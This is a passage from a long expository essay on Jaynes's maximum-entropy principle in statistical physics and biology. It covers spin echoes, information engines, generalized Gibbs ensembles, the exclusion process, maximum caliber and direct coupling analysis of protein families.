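At most times this product is positive for some groups and negative for others, so the total is close to zero. At t = 2τ it equals sin²(δτ), which is never negative and averages one half, so the echo is about half as strong as the original signal. Pulses of 120 degrees give the strongest echo, about 65 per cent.

The echo weakens if the experimenter waits longer before the second pulse, because the protons disturb one another and exchange energy with the liquid. In glycerine, this decay has a time constant of 23 milliseconds, so it reduces the echo by about 4 per cent when the pulses are half a millisecond apart and by almost 99 per cent when they are 50 milliseconds apart.

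Just before the second pulse, the liquid is not in equilibrium, because the direction of each proton still depends on the field where it is and on the time since the first pulse. It is not in equilibrium by Myrvold's standard either, because a feasible experiment could still reveal its past. But the coil detects nothing, so someone who measured only the total magnetisation might think the liquid was in equilibrium. Jaynes called the echo a gross violation of any version of the second law that doesn't specify a system's history.

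Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, objects to describing Hahn's experiment as Loschmidt's imagined reversal of all molecular motions. He points out that Hahn explained it by the ordinary motion of independent spins in an uneven field, which implies no violation of the second law. Jeener's point is compatible with Jaynes's view, since Jaynes's version of the law doesn't cover the state between the pulses.

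The maximum-entropy distribution for zero magnetisation would wrongly predict no echo. Jaynes would say that it leaves out the first pulse, and he proposed extending the method to include information about a system's past. But the echo doesn't depend on anyone having that information. A timer can produce it in an empty laboratory by sending the second pulse, and a physicist who knows the system's whole history can't produce it without a pulse generator. Jaynes also says that the longer we watch a system without seeing it change, the more confident we can be that it will not behave abnormally. How long we need to watch depends on the material, and for the protons in glycerine a few tenths of a second is enough.

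### Turning a measurement into work

In Szilard's engine, someone finds out which half of a box contains a single molecule, then lets the molecule push a partition into the empty half. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues described an experiment of this type in *Information heat engine* (2010). They fixed a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate at one point, so the pair could rotate as water molecules hit it. An electric field made the pair's energy vary with its angle like a spiral staircase, with steps comparable to kT. Left alone, the pair jumped down more often than up.

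Every 44 milliseconds, a computer with a camera measured the angle. If a chance knock had raised the pair into a certain region, the computer switched the field 1.1 milliseconds later, which made it hard for the pair to slip back. Otherwise the computer did nothing. With this rule the pair climbed the staircase, gaining on average 0.062 kT more free energy (energy available for work) per cycle than the switching supplied.

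The pair was in the chosen region in a fraction p = 0.059 of the measurements, so each measurement gave an average of −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) = 0.22 nats of information. Theory allows a gain of at most kT times this number, and the experiment achieved 28 per cent of that limit. The second law still holds for the whole apparatus, because the computer and camera use energy too. Carroll (2010), in *Using Information to Extract Energy*, objects to the common description of the result as turning information into energy, because the energy comes from the heat of the water and the information lets the experimenter extract it.

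This is the best evidence that information can matter physically, but nobody had to know anything during the experiment. The information was the match between the computer's record and the beads' positions. When the computer waited much longer before switching, the beads moved down the staircase because the record was out of date.

Beliefs do affect the result when someone has to decide what to do. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) argues that thermodynamics should study agents who must extract work from an estimated state, since nobody knows a real state completely. In Szilard's box, for example, a detector might report that the molecule is in the left half, with such reports being right 90 per cent of the time. An experimenter who believes the report with probability q maximizes the work she expects by sliding the partition until the left part fills a fraction q of the box. If she is right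 about the detector and q is 0.9, she gains 0.37 kT on average. If she trusts it too much and q is 0.99, she gains only 0.22 kT. If she thinks it is usually wrong and q is 0.1, she loses 1.39 kT. Her credence determines where she moves the partition, but the work she gets also depends on how often the detector is right.

### Relative but objective

The philosophers Robertson and Prunkl (2023) argue in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that entropy is relative to resources and still objective. In their version of the Gibbs paradox, Alice can distinguish two gases and Bob cannot. Alice assigns an entropy to the mixing because she loses the chance to do work, while Bob assigns none. They compare this to special relativity, in which the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on its value in any given frame. Similarly, everyone can agree that mixing the two kinds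 of argon has an entropy of 5.8 joules per kelvin relative to Whifnium and Whafnium pistons, and zero relative to ordinary equipment. The equipment need not belong to a human being. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that resource-relative quantities are less fundamental than others but just as objective.

The argument is convincing, though the comparison with relativity is not exact. No reference frame is better than another, but Alice can work out Bob's description by ignoring the difference between the gases, while Bob cannot work out hers.

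*Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory* (2025) argues for the opposing view with an extreme case. Someone who treats a system's whole phase space as a single cell will say that the system is always in equilibrium, because nothing in that description ever changes. Jaynes, however, required the chosen quantities to be reproducibly related, for example by an equation of state. Only experiment can show which quantities are, as physicists have also found with isolated quantum gases. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, similarly find that in quantum systems the values of thermodynamic quantities depend on the precision of the instruments but the laws do not.

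Robertson and Prunkl also use quantum probabilities to show that the distinction between heat and work need not depend on human minds. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, reply that objective probabilities would not remove the appearance of subjectivity, because that appearance comes from the relational character of thermodynamics. They base their argument on passive states, from which nobody can extract work by changing the external fields and then returning them to their original values. The canonical state can be described without mentioning anyone's beliefs, as a state that is passive and stays passive however many copies of it are taken together.

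If they are right, Jaynes's examples give little support to the epistemic reading of probabilities, because the entropy of mixing argon would be zero relative to ordinary equipment whether the probabilities of statistical mechanics were credences or chances.

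## How experiments test the choice of constraints

Under Jaynes's rule, a physicist imposes the averages she knows as constraints. For a gas in a flask, the average energy and the number of molecules are enough. This may be because they are what she knows, or because collisions randomize everything else about the gas but conserve these two quantities. Both reasons lead to the same constraints for a gas in a flask, but since 2006 physicists have studied gases for which they lead to different ones.

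### Atoms on a line

In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss used laser beams to confine ultracold rubidium atoms to 3,000 parallel tubes, so narrow that the atoms could move only lengthwise. Each tube held 110 atoms on average, according to Penn State's *Gases in One Dimension* (2006). The physicists set half the atoms moving right and half left. The two groups swung back and forth like the steel balls of a Newton's cradle, meeting twice in each 13-millisecond cycle.

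About three collisions per atom are enough to bring a three-dimensional gas to thermal equilibrium, according to lecture slides from Penn State (2015). In the tubes, atoms that had collided thousands of times were still swinging as far as they had at the start. Their momenta never settled into the bell-shaped curve that the canonical distribution predicts.

When two atoms of equal mass collide, their total momentum and total energy stay the same. Suppose their momenta are 3 and −1 in some unit, so that the momenta add up to 2 and their squares to 10. On a line, only the pair 3 and −1 meets both conditions, so the atoms either keep their momenta or swap them, and the tube contains the same set of momenta as before. In three dimensions, the atoms can fly apart in any direction, and repeated collisions soon scramble the momenta.

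For quantum atoms that interact only on contact, the distribution of momentum-like numbers called rapidities stays exactly constant. Physicists call a system integrable if, roughly, it has as many independent conserved quantities as ways of moving.

A physicist who knew only the energy and the number of atoms would get a wrong prediction from Jaynes's rule. In 2007, Rigol, Dunjko and colleagues, in *Relaxation in a Completely Integrable Many-Body Quantum System*, proposed keeping the rule and imposing every conserved quantity:

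ρ = exp(−λ₁I₁ − λ₂I₂ − …) / Z

Here ρ is the density matrix, the I's are the conserved quantities, and each λ is a multiplier set so that the corresponding I keeps its initial average. This distribution, the generalized Gibbs ensemble, has the form of Jaynes's general solution for several known averages and reduces to the canonical distribution if energy is the only conserved quantity.

Rigol and colleagues tested the choice of constraints by simulating 30 atoms on a row of 600 sites, with at most one atom per site. These atoms have the same energies as 30 imaginary particles that pass through one another freely. The conserved quantities are the average numbers of imaginary particles with each of the 600 possible momenta. Each average is between 0 and 1, so each momentum behaves like a two-level particle at its own temperature. For example, an average of 0.27 requires a Lagrange multiplier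 of log(0.73/0.27), or 0.99.

The momenta of the real atoms are not conserved, so predicting them is a meaningful test. When the simulated gas expanded from the middle 150 sites to all 600, the distribution of these momenta changed and then settled. The generalized ensemble matched the final distribution almost exactly, but the ordinary one did not. In a second simulation, the distribution began with four peaks, and all four remained, as the generalized ensemble predicted.

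### Known but not conserved

At the start of the expansion, we also know that all 30 atoms are in the middle 150 sites. Once the gas has spread out, only about a quarter of them are still there, so the initial number would be a false constraint on the later state.

Using the initial information correctly means working out what it implies later. An average measured at the start is also the average, at any later time, of the function of the atoms' current positions and momenta that gives the measured quantity's initial value. For a conserved quantity, this function is the quantity itself. For the number of atoms in the middle, it is an intricate combination of all the atoms' positions and momenta, which no feasible measurement could detect. Imposing its average would lower the Gibbs entropy but leave the predictions almost unchanged, just as Bob's knowledge that his gas was once in the left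 half of the box makes no difference to what he will measure.

A conserved quantity, however, affects the final state whether or not anyone knows about it, so the dynamics determines which averages matter. Jaynes could accept this, since he left the listing of states and their properties to physics. But it means that a physicist who imposes exactly what she knows may have too few constraints or some useless ones.

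Conservation laws alone do not determine the distribution either. Caprara and Vulpiani (2018), in *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?*, discuss a model by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam in which randomly chosen pairs of particles repeatedly pool their energy and divide it again. If every division is equally likely, the energies approach the exponential distribution that maximises the entropy for the given average. If the particles always divide the energy evenly, every particle ends up with the average energy. Both rules conserve energy, but Liouville's theorem excludes the even division in an isolated gas, because it would map many microstates onto few. The success of the maximum-entropy distribution therefore depends on Liouville's theorem as well as on energy conservation.

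Caprara and Vulpiani call the canonical distribution the maximum-entropy principle's only relevant success in physics. The generalized Gibbs ensemble is not clearly a second success, even though Rigol and colleagues proposed it years before anyone observed it, because they took only the formula from Jaynes and got the constraints from mechanics.

### Observing the generalized ensemble

In *Experimental Observation of a Generalized Gibbs Ensemble* (2014), Langen, Erne and colleagues split a one-dimensional gas of rubidium atoms lengthwise into two nearly identical halves. After a delay they let the halves overlap, producing interference fringes like those of two overlapping light beams. The position of the fringes at each point shows how far out of step the two halves are there. From about 150 repetitions, they calculated how strongly any two points were correlated.

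The conserved quantities were the strengths of the gas's sound-like vibrations. When the experimenters split the gas in the usual way, one temperature described all the vibrations. When they split it differently, vibrations symmetric about the centre of the gas gained energy and the others lost it. The table shows how well three descriptions fit the relaxed gas in the second case. The reduced χ² compares the mismatch with the measurement error, and a good fit gives a value near 1.

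| Description | Number of temperatures | Reduced χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gibbs ensemble | 1 | about 25 |
| One temperature for symmetric vibrations, one for the others | 2 | about 6 |
| One for each of the 9 lowest vibrations, one for the rest | 10 | close to 1 |

In the two-temperature description, the symmetric vibrations are nearly three times as hot as the others. The gas has far more than ten conserved quantities, but those beyond the ten affect the measured correlations too little to detect.

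Langen and colleagues fitted the strengths of the vibrations to the relaxed gas instead of measuring them at the start, so the good fit in the last row is weak evidence by itself. But the same fitted strengths also described how the correlations had developed over time, and they predicted correlations among up to ten points, which were not used in the fit.

In *Observation of a generalized Gibbs ensemble in photonics*, Bastianello, Tikan and colleagues (2025) measured the constraints separately. They sent random light waves through 900 metres of optical fibre, in which light obeys an integrable equation. From a thousand recordings at each end, they calculated the distribution of a quantity that corresponds to rapidity and determines all the conserved quantities. The distribution was the same at both ends. They used it, with the formula for the generalized ensemble, to predict how often the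 light would have each level of power. When the light was strongly nonlinear (so that the waves affected one another), the power statistics changed greatly in the fibre, and the prediction agreed well with the measurements. These light waves are classical, so the generalized ensemble also applies outside quantum gases.

Other recent work on atoms is consistent with this. *Hydrodynamization in 1D Bose gases at nonzero temperature* also treats the conserved rapidities as determining the state a gas settles into. Physics World's *Atomic system acts like a quantum Newton's cradle* describes measurements in which a one-dimensional gas carried mass and energy without dissipation.

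However, no real gas is exactly integrable, and the list of constraints can change with time. In *Exceptionally Slow Relaxation from Micro-canonical to Canonical Ensembles* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues released rubidium atoms 120 micrometres from the centre of a narrow trap, so that all of them had nearly the same energy. For up to four seconds, or about 27 swings, the gas kept the flat-topped density profile that atoms of equal energy produce. It then gradually took on the bell-shaped profile of the canonical distribution.

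The atoms had more than five times the energy needed to excite sideways motion, and Wang and colleagues attribute the change to collisions that transferred a little energy to that motion. The gas relaxed faster when the experimenters made the atoms interact more strongly, as expected if collisions were the cause. They knew the atoms' initial energies equally well throughout, but this information stopped being useful once the collisions had redistributed the energy.

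### Systems with a current

A metal rod between a hot and a cold body can reach a steady state, but heat keeps flowing through it, so it is not in equilibrium. The exclusion process is a simple model of such a system. Particles occupy a row of sites, at most one per site, and hop left or right at equal rates into empty neighbouring sites. If a source adds particles to the first site when it is empty and a drain removes them from the last site, both at the same rate as the hops, particles flow steadily along the row.

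With only two sites there are four possible states. In the long run, the row must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which gives these probabilities:

| Both empty | Only the first full | Only the second full | Both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The first site is full 2/3 of the time, and the second 1/3. If we know only these two averages, the maximum-entropy distribution makes the sites independent and gives a probability of 2/9 that both are full, instead of the actual 1/6. Measuring the average flow from one site to the next would not help, because it is proportional to the difference between their average occupations, which we have already imposed.

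In a row of 100 sites, a particle on site 25 makes a particle on site 75 slightly less likely, and this effect is still about a third as strong as the effect on site 26. In most bodies in equilibrium, such correlations die out over a few molecules. Here each correlation is tiny, but together the correlations among all 4,950 pairs of sites halve the variance of the total number of particles. Maximizing entropy with only the correct average for every site imposed gives a standard deviation of 4.1 for the total, when the true figure is 2.9.

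Aurell (2016), in *The Maximum Entropy Fallacy Redux?*, regards these long-range correlations as the decisive objection to the principle. Physicists know the steady distribution of the exclusion process exactly and can write it as an exponential, like a canonical distribution. But the exponent contains interactions between pairs of sites at every distance, and among three sites, four sites and so on. Obtaining this distribution by maximising entropy would require a constraint for each interaction. Jaynes's phrase "whatever is known" would then cover so much that the maximisation is "in practice an empty concept".

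In the two-site row, for example, the two averages and the probability that both sites are full determine all four probabilities, so the entropy can no longer vary. For 100 sites, a complete list would have about 10³⁰ constraints.

### Maximising over histories

Jaynes's own answer to systems that change with time was to assign probabilities to whole histories instead of momentary states. Physicists call the method maximum caliber. Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Caliber*, review it. If Γ is a history and F(Γ) is a quantity whose average over histories we know, such as the total flow, the method gives

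p(Γ) = q(Γ) exp(−γF(Γ)) / Z

where q(Γ) is the weight of the history before we learn the average, and γ is a multiplier that gives F the right average.

For example, suppose a molecule has two shapes, and we know only that it switches between them an average of ten times in 100 steps. Maximizing entropy then gives every history with the same number of switches the same probability. The molecule therefore switches with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever it did before, and the number of switches has a standard deviation of 3. Modellers often assume that a system's next step depends only on its present state, but here that follows from maximizing entropy.

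Near equilibrium, maximum caliber reproduces several established laws, including Lars Onsager's reciprocal relation, by which a temperature difference drives a flow of particles exactly as effectively as a suitably defined concentration difference drives a flow of heat. The usual law of diffusion gives only the average flow, but maximum caliber also gives the variation around it. In the earlier example of sugar in neighbouring cells, a net 25 particles cross from the left cell to the middle one at each step on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so the flow runs backwards in about one step in eight. Maximum caliber predicts that such flows follow a bell-shaped curve, and experiments have confirmed this.

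Maximum caliber can also estimate how quickly a molecule moves between its possible shapes from how often each shape occurs. If shape B is four times as common as shape A, then in equilibrium the rate from A to B must be four times the rate from B to A. This ratio alone does not determine the two rates. If the average overall rate is also known, maximum caliber makes each rate proportional to the square root of the new shape's population divided by the old shape's, so the rate from A to B is 2 and the rate from B to A is ½, in the same unit. Dixit and colleagues report that this rule agrees with the behaviour of small peptides, which are short protein-like chains, and of some gene networks.

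These results are useful but do not show that the method is necessary. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to solve the diffusion problem, and the tests they describe on artificial gene circuits used data simulated from known models. They also say that nobody yet knows enough about which constraints are appropriate far from equilibrium.

For the exclusion process, however, working with histories does remove the need for 10³⁰ constraints, which answers Aurell's complaint about their number. If every permitted move happens at the same rate, the probability of a history from a given starting arrangement depends only on the number of moves made and on the number of moves available at each moment, added up over time. If we impose the correct averages of these two totals and let the particles make only the permitted moves, the maximum-caliber distribution is the exclusion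 process itself, including its long-range correlations. But the obvious reason for choosing these two totals, out of everything one could average over a history, is that we already know how the particles move.

### Can the principle be wrong?

Jaynes accepted that no experiment could refute his rule of maximising entropy, because one can always blame a failed prediction on a missing constraint. Dixit and colleagues similarly blame the model or the data rather than the rule.

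But an experiment can refute a claim that particular constraints are sufficient. The experiment with atoms in tubes showed that energy and particle number do not suffice for a one-dimensional gas. Similarly, one temperature does not suffice for the gas that Langen and colleagues split in the second way, and the average occupation of every site does not suffice for the exclusion process. Results of the last kind have falsified the hope that a few averages of the momentary state are enough for systems with a current, which made maximum entropy attractive for those systems. Aurell goes further and writes that such results have conclusively falsified maximum entropy itself.

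Whether it is reasonable to blame a missing constraint depends on whether anyone can find that constraint independently. This question arose for a chain of quantum spins, each of which interacts with its neighbours. In *Correlations after Quantum Quenches in the XXZ Spin Chain*, Pozsgay, Mestyán and colleagues (2014) simulated a chain that started with its spins bound in pairs. The correlations between nearby spins settled at values clearly different from those of the generalized Gibbs ensemble, although the calculation included all the local conserved quantities then known (sums of terms that each involve a small block of neighbouring spins). A separate method, based on how much the initial state overlaps with each possible final state, agreed with the simulation. They concluded that the ensemble fails as a general description.

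But the list of conserved quantities was incomplete, as other physicists had just discovered some whose terms are not confined to small blocks. *Complete Generalized Gibbs Ensemble in an Interacting Theory* (Ilievski, De Nardis and colleagues, 2015) extended these to a wider class of chains and added them to the calculation. For a chain that started with its spins alternately up and down, the ensemble then gave exactly the same final state as the separate method. One can prove from the chain's equations that the added quantities never change, without using the correlations that the ensemble had got wrong. Adding the measured correlations as constraints would also have removed the disagreement, but it would not have explained anything.

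A defender of the maximum-entropy rule can also change the entropy. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* points out that different entropies combined with different constraints can give the same distribution, so a good fit does not by itself favour Shannon's formula. In an integrable system, however, mechanics supplies the constraints, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result. If the spin chain had still disagreed with the ensemble after Ilievski and colleagues completed the list of constraints, a defender could have said only that the chain had not finished relaxing or that Shannon's entropy was the wrong one to maximise. The rule would have remained valid as logic, but physicists would have had little reason to use it.

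### What Planck's quanta show

Defenders of the principle like to cite Planck's quantum hypothesis as a missing constraint that a failed prediction revealed. In classical mechanics, a vibration of frequency ν can have any energy, and the canonical distribution gives it an average energy of kT, whatever its frequency. Measurements of the radiation inside hot cavities showed much less energy than this at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements, and then derived it by dividing the energy into portions of size hν and counting the ways to share them out. In modern terms, the vibration can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on, and its average energy is

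hν / (exp(hν/kT) − 1)

This is 0.58kT if hν equals kT, but only 0.034kT if hν is 5kT.

The hypothesis changed the list of possible states, so it is not a constraint in the sense of an average that the distribution must match. One could call it a constraint in a looser sense, because it gives all other energies probability zero, but no measured average required this.

A physicist in 1900 who looked for missing averages could have kept classical mechanics and imposed the measured energy at each frequency separately, as in a generalized Gibbs ensemble. The resulting distribution would have fitted the measured spectrum perfectly but given the wrong energy fluctuations. For a vibration with hν equal to 5kT, it makes the standard deviation of the energy equal to the average, 0.034kT, while Planck's energies give 0.41kT, about twelve times as much. The physicist would also have had to measure the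 energies again for every temperature. And because the cavity walls absorb and emit radiation, energy can pass from one frequency to another, so the energy at each frequency is not conserved and there was no physical reason to impose it.

In 1905 the physicist James Jeans proposed another explanation for the failure, one that did not require quanta. He argued that the high-frequency vibrations gain energy so slowly that the radiation never reaches equilibrium. This was reasonable, and Wang and colleagues later found slow relaxation in their one-dimensional gas. The wrong prediction therefore showed that the classical account was missing something, but not what it was missing. Evidence for quanta came from other measurements that the same constant h could explain, such as the fall in the heat capacity of solids at low temperatures, which Einstein derived from Planck's energies in 1907.

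## Successful predictions from a model that did not generate the data

In physics, conservation laws help to show which averages a maximum-entropy distribution must match. Biologists have no such laws for protein sequences or nerve cells, and hardly any of them believe that a maximum-entropy distribution produced their data, yet they have made some very good predictions with these distributions. In 2016, Erik van Nimwegen and Erik Aurell published separate articles in *PLoS Computational Biology* that gave different explanations of why the predictions succeeded. Van Nimwegen defended Jaynes's principle, while Aurell argued that the principle had nothing to do with the success.

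### Reading contacts from related proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Related proteins in different species usually have much the same shape, even if their sequences differ at most positions. Biologists arrange the sequences in a table called an alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position. Two positions far apart on the chain may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation at one weakens the contact, a suitable mutation at the other can restore it, so the two columns tend to vary together. A correlation between columns is therefore evidence of a contact.

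However, correlations also arise between positions that don't touch. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C vary together too. Stein, Marks and Sander (2015), in *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models*, explain the problem with three variables like these. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C, and A is linked to C only through B. The correlation between A and C is then 0.64, which may be stronger than that of a real contact elsewhere. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of B, is

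(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

Here it is zero, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64.

Direct coupling analysis does something similar for all the positions at once. The method comes from Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*. They collected 2,546 pairs of bacterial proteins that pass signals to each other, and joined each pair into one long sequence. They then looked for the distribution over sequences that has the largest entropy among those that match two sets of frequencies: how often each amino acid occurs at each position, and how often each combination of two occurs at each pair of positions. The result is

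P(a₁, …, a_L) = exp(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)) / Z

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, and L is the number of positions. The term hᵢ is position i's preference for an amino acid, and the coupling eᵢⱼ is how strongly positions i and j favour a combination. The second sum runs over all pairs of positions. Physicists call this a Potts model, and it has the form of a canonical distribution whose energy is minus the exponent.

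Weigt and colleagues began with 32 pairs of positions, one in each protein, that had unusually strong correlations. In the model, 9 of these correlations came from strong direct couplings and 22 from the combined effect of many weak ones. They took the 9 pairs as the likely contacts.

A faster approximation made it possible to test the method widely. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, applied it to 131 families whose structures were already known. They counted two positions as a contact if their nearest atoms were within 8 ångströms, and ignored positions close together on the chain. On average, 84 per cent of the 20 highest-ranked pairs were contacts. The median number of pairs that could be accepted before accuracy fell below 70 per cent was 52 for direct coupling analysis and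 5 for ranking by simple correlation. Neuwald and Altschul (2018), in *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings*, confirmed with very high significance that couplings are associated with contacts in 30 large groups of related proteins.

Neural networks such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which are trained on known structures, have since replaced the method in structure prediction. Biologists still use the method's formula to design proteins, for example in *Generative Landscapes and Dynamics to Design Functional Multidomain Artificial Transmembrane Transporters*.

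Evolution does not draw sequences independently from this distribution, since the proteins in a family descend from common ancestors. The fitted model doesn't match the data exactly either. For a protein of 100 positions it has about two million adjustable couplings, far more than the number of sequences, so Morcos and colleagues averaged the observed frequencies with uniform ones. A combination that occurred in 20 per cent of sequences was therefore treated as occurring in about 10 per cent. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* uses an even less realistic model, which treats amino acids as continuous quantities, but that model also predicts contacts.

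### Van Nimwegen's evolving population

In *Inferring Contacting Residues within and between Proteins* (2016), van Nimwegen says he met this puzzle as a doctoral student. He wanted to predict how many individuals would have each level of fitness in a population evolving by mutation and selection. He assumed that individuals of equal fitness spread evenly over all the genotypes with that fitness, as maximising the entropy implies. The predictions were excellent, but when he tried to prove the assumption, he found that it was false. Populations concentrate at some genotypes and are sparse at others, depending on which genotypes a single mutation connects.

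For example, suppose genotypes A, B and C are equally fit. A single mutation can turn A into B or B into C, or the reverse, and every other mutation is fatal. B gains mutants from both A and C, so in a large population the shares of the three genotypes settle at about 29, 41 and 29 per cent instead of a third each. An individual then has on average 1.41 possible harmless mutations, against 1.33 if the shares were equal. If mutations are rare, this difference hardly changes how fast the population grows. Assuming equal shares therefore predicts the population's size almost correctly, even though the shares themselves are clearly wrong.

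Van Nimwegen found an explanation for these successes in Jaynes's book on probability. If a maximum-entropy distribution expresses only what follows from certain averages, as Jaynes held, it need not match the frequencies in nature. Its predictions succeed when the averages contain enough information to answer the question. Van Nimwegen concludes that it does not matter what the true distribution is, or whether one exists.

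Van Nimwegen's best example is the simplest model of a protein family, which uses only the frequencies at single positions and treats the positions as independent. This is unrealistic, since amino acids in a folded protein affect one another, but biologists use extended versions of the model to recognise new members of thousands of families. It works because a family occupies a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. If the family used the equivalent of 8 of the 20 amino acids at each of 100 positions, only about one sequence in 10⁴⁰ would look like a member by chance. The model is useless, however, for designing new members. He says that direct coupling analysis likewise succeeds because the pair frequencies contain enough information to find contacts, which doesn't imply that they are enough for anything else.

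This explains well why a false distribution can be useful, but not why pair frequencies should be enough. For a gas, the corresponding answer is that the motion of the molecules makes other information irrelevant to feasible measurements. For proteins, saying that "the pair frequencies contain enough information" mostly restates that the predictions succeeded.

### Aurell's objections

Aurell first argues that the distribution inferred by direct coupling analysis doesn't represent what the biologist using it knows, an argument he calls elementary but decisive. Jaynes's rule is to maximise the entropy subject to everything we know. The biologist knows the whole alignment but keeps only the pair frequencies.

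Van Nimwegen answers that no model can include everything we know. For example, we also know who submitted each sequence to the database, and might know whether that person was wearing a yellow sweater. Much of science consists in finding out which facts matter.

He is right that we have to choose, but in saying so he concedes Aurell's point. A reasoner who uses only the information she thinks relevant or convenient no longer represents what she knows. Some of the omitted facts, unlike the sweater, are obviously relevant. One is how often three amino acids occur together, which Weigt and colleagues left out because they had too little data to estimate it. Two positions have 441 possible combinations (counting a gap as a 21st amino acid), and three have 9,261, more than the number of sequences. That is a good statistical reason for leaving it out, but it concerns which frequencies one can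 estimate reliably. As Aurell points out, some of the most widely used versions of the method fit the couplings from the complete sequences, without reducing the alignment to pair frequencies.

The same formula can also be derived without Jaynes's principle. *Rediscovering the power of pairwise interactions* (2007) notes that assuming the exponential form and choosing the couplings that make the observed sequences most probable gives the maximum-entropy distribution. A biologist who rejects the principle can therefore use the model, but still has to explain why the exponential form suits proteins.

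Aurell's other main argument concerns the relation between the fitted model and whatever produced the data. Let P be the true distribution and P\* the pairwise model with the same frequencies. For every other pairwise model Q,

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖P\*) + D(P\*‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

D is never negative, so P\* is the pairwise model closest to the true distribution P, much as the foot of a perpendicular is the point on a plane closest to a point above it. This is why Aurell describes the fit as a projection. More data will give a more precise estimate of P\* but won't reduce the distance D(P‖P\*), which is zero only if a pairwise model generated the data.

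The projection can produce couplings that are not in the true process. Suppose three positions can each be on or off, and the state with all three on has nine times the weight of each of the other seven states. If any one position is off, the other two are independent. But each position is on with probability 0.75, and each pair is on together with probability 0.625, compared with 0.5625 if the positions were independent. The pairwise fit can reproduce this excess only through pairwise couplings. It gives each pair a coupling of 1.26, which multiplies the weight of both being on by 3.5, whether the third position is on or off.

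| Positions on | True probability | Pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| Exactly one | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Exactly two | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| All three | 0.563 | 0.543 |

The couplings are not parameters of the real process, but a biologist might still be right to use them to find contacts. If the three positions affect one another because they all touch, three strong couplings correctly indicate three contacts. Aurell's argument therefore refutes the claim that the couplings are real parameters, which van Nimwegen does not make, although readers could easily infer it from the formula.

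P\* has the largest entropy of all the distributions with the observed pair frequencies, and it is also the pairwise model nearest to the true distribution. But the projection shows that the model's success depends on how far the true distribution is from the pairwise family and whether the difference matters for the question. Van Nimwegen can ignore the true distribution when he calculates, but he needs to consider it to explain why the calculation worked.

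### Gaps, rings and common ancestors

Aurell and van Nimwegen draw opposite lessons from the same failure of the method. Proteins gain and lose stretches of sequence as they evolve, so the gaps in an alignment come in long runs. The pairwise model makes these runs extremely improbable, and Aurell compares them to long strings of sixes from a fair die. Adding a term for runs of gaps improves the contact predictions. Van Nimwegen thinks the wrong prediction revealed a missing constraint, as in Jaynes's account of quantum theory. Aurell thinks it shows the harm of throwing information away. The gaps do not settle which description is better, because biologists knew about insertions and deletions before anyone fitted a model.

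Other errors support van Nimwegen's view that wrong predictions are informative. Morcos and colleagues found three strongly coupled pairs of amino acids that were far apart within a protein whose copies assemble into a ring of seven. All three pairs turned out to be contacts between neighbouring copies. In an enzyme that protects bacteria against an antibiotic, two coupled amino acids are more than 14 ångströms apart within one copy. But the working enzyme consists of two copies, and the two amino acids, one from each copy, hold the same manganese ion, which does not appear in the alignment.

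Van Nimwegen weakens his own case by admitting that the usual way of extracting contacts from the model is "rather ad hoc". Under probability theory, one would compare possible sets of contacts by how probable each makes the alignment. Direct coupling analysis instead assumes that every pair interacts and ranks the pairs by strength. Van Nimwegen and Lukas Burger had earlier built a method that follows the theory more closely, but it assumes that the contacts form a tree, a network without loops. In the test by Morcos and colleagues, this method predicted a median of 25 pairs before its accuracy fell below 70 per cent, about half as many as direct coupling analysis.

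The other admission is that sequences from closely related species are not independent evidence, because they are similar whether or not any contact requires it. Practitioners correct for this by giving less weight to sequences that are more than 80 per cent identical to others in the alignment. The correction is ad hoc, and van Nimwegen says it is crucial to the method's performance. If so, the method's success depends partly on information about ancestry that is not in the raw pair frequencies.

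Simulated data are useful here because the true couplings are known. Ngampruetikorn, Sachdeva and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring couplings in networks across order-disorder phase transitions*, drew samples from a pairwise model, so the family of models was right. With 2,000 samples, ranking pairs by simple correlation identified the true interactions better than the approximation that Morcos and colleagues used. With 10,000 samples, the approximation did better where correlations were strong. For proteins, data are scarce, as in the smaller simulated sample, and the family is wrong, yet the approximation does better than correlation, so whether a model is true is evidently a poor guide to how well it finds contacts.

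Aurell leaves open why the method works. He considers whether biologists simply have too few sequences for a richer model to do better, but doubts it because improving on the method has proved hard even as data accumulate. He is more intrigued by the possibility that evolution tends to produce exponential distributions, as heat exchange does. This happens over long periods in one mathematical model of evolution. The idea would give the distribution a physical interpretation, but it requires evolution to behave like a system in equilibrium, and Aurell's other example, the exclusion process, shows how badly simple exponential models can fail when something keeps flowing through a system.

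### Proteins made from the model

Finding contacts tests only the ranking of the couplings. A harder test is to draw new sequences from the distribution, make the proteins and see whether they fold. Van Nimwegen considered it an open question whether a distribution fitted to pair frequencies would pass this test, though he knew of one encouraging result.

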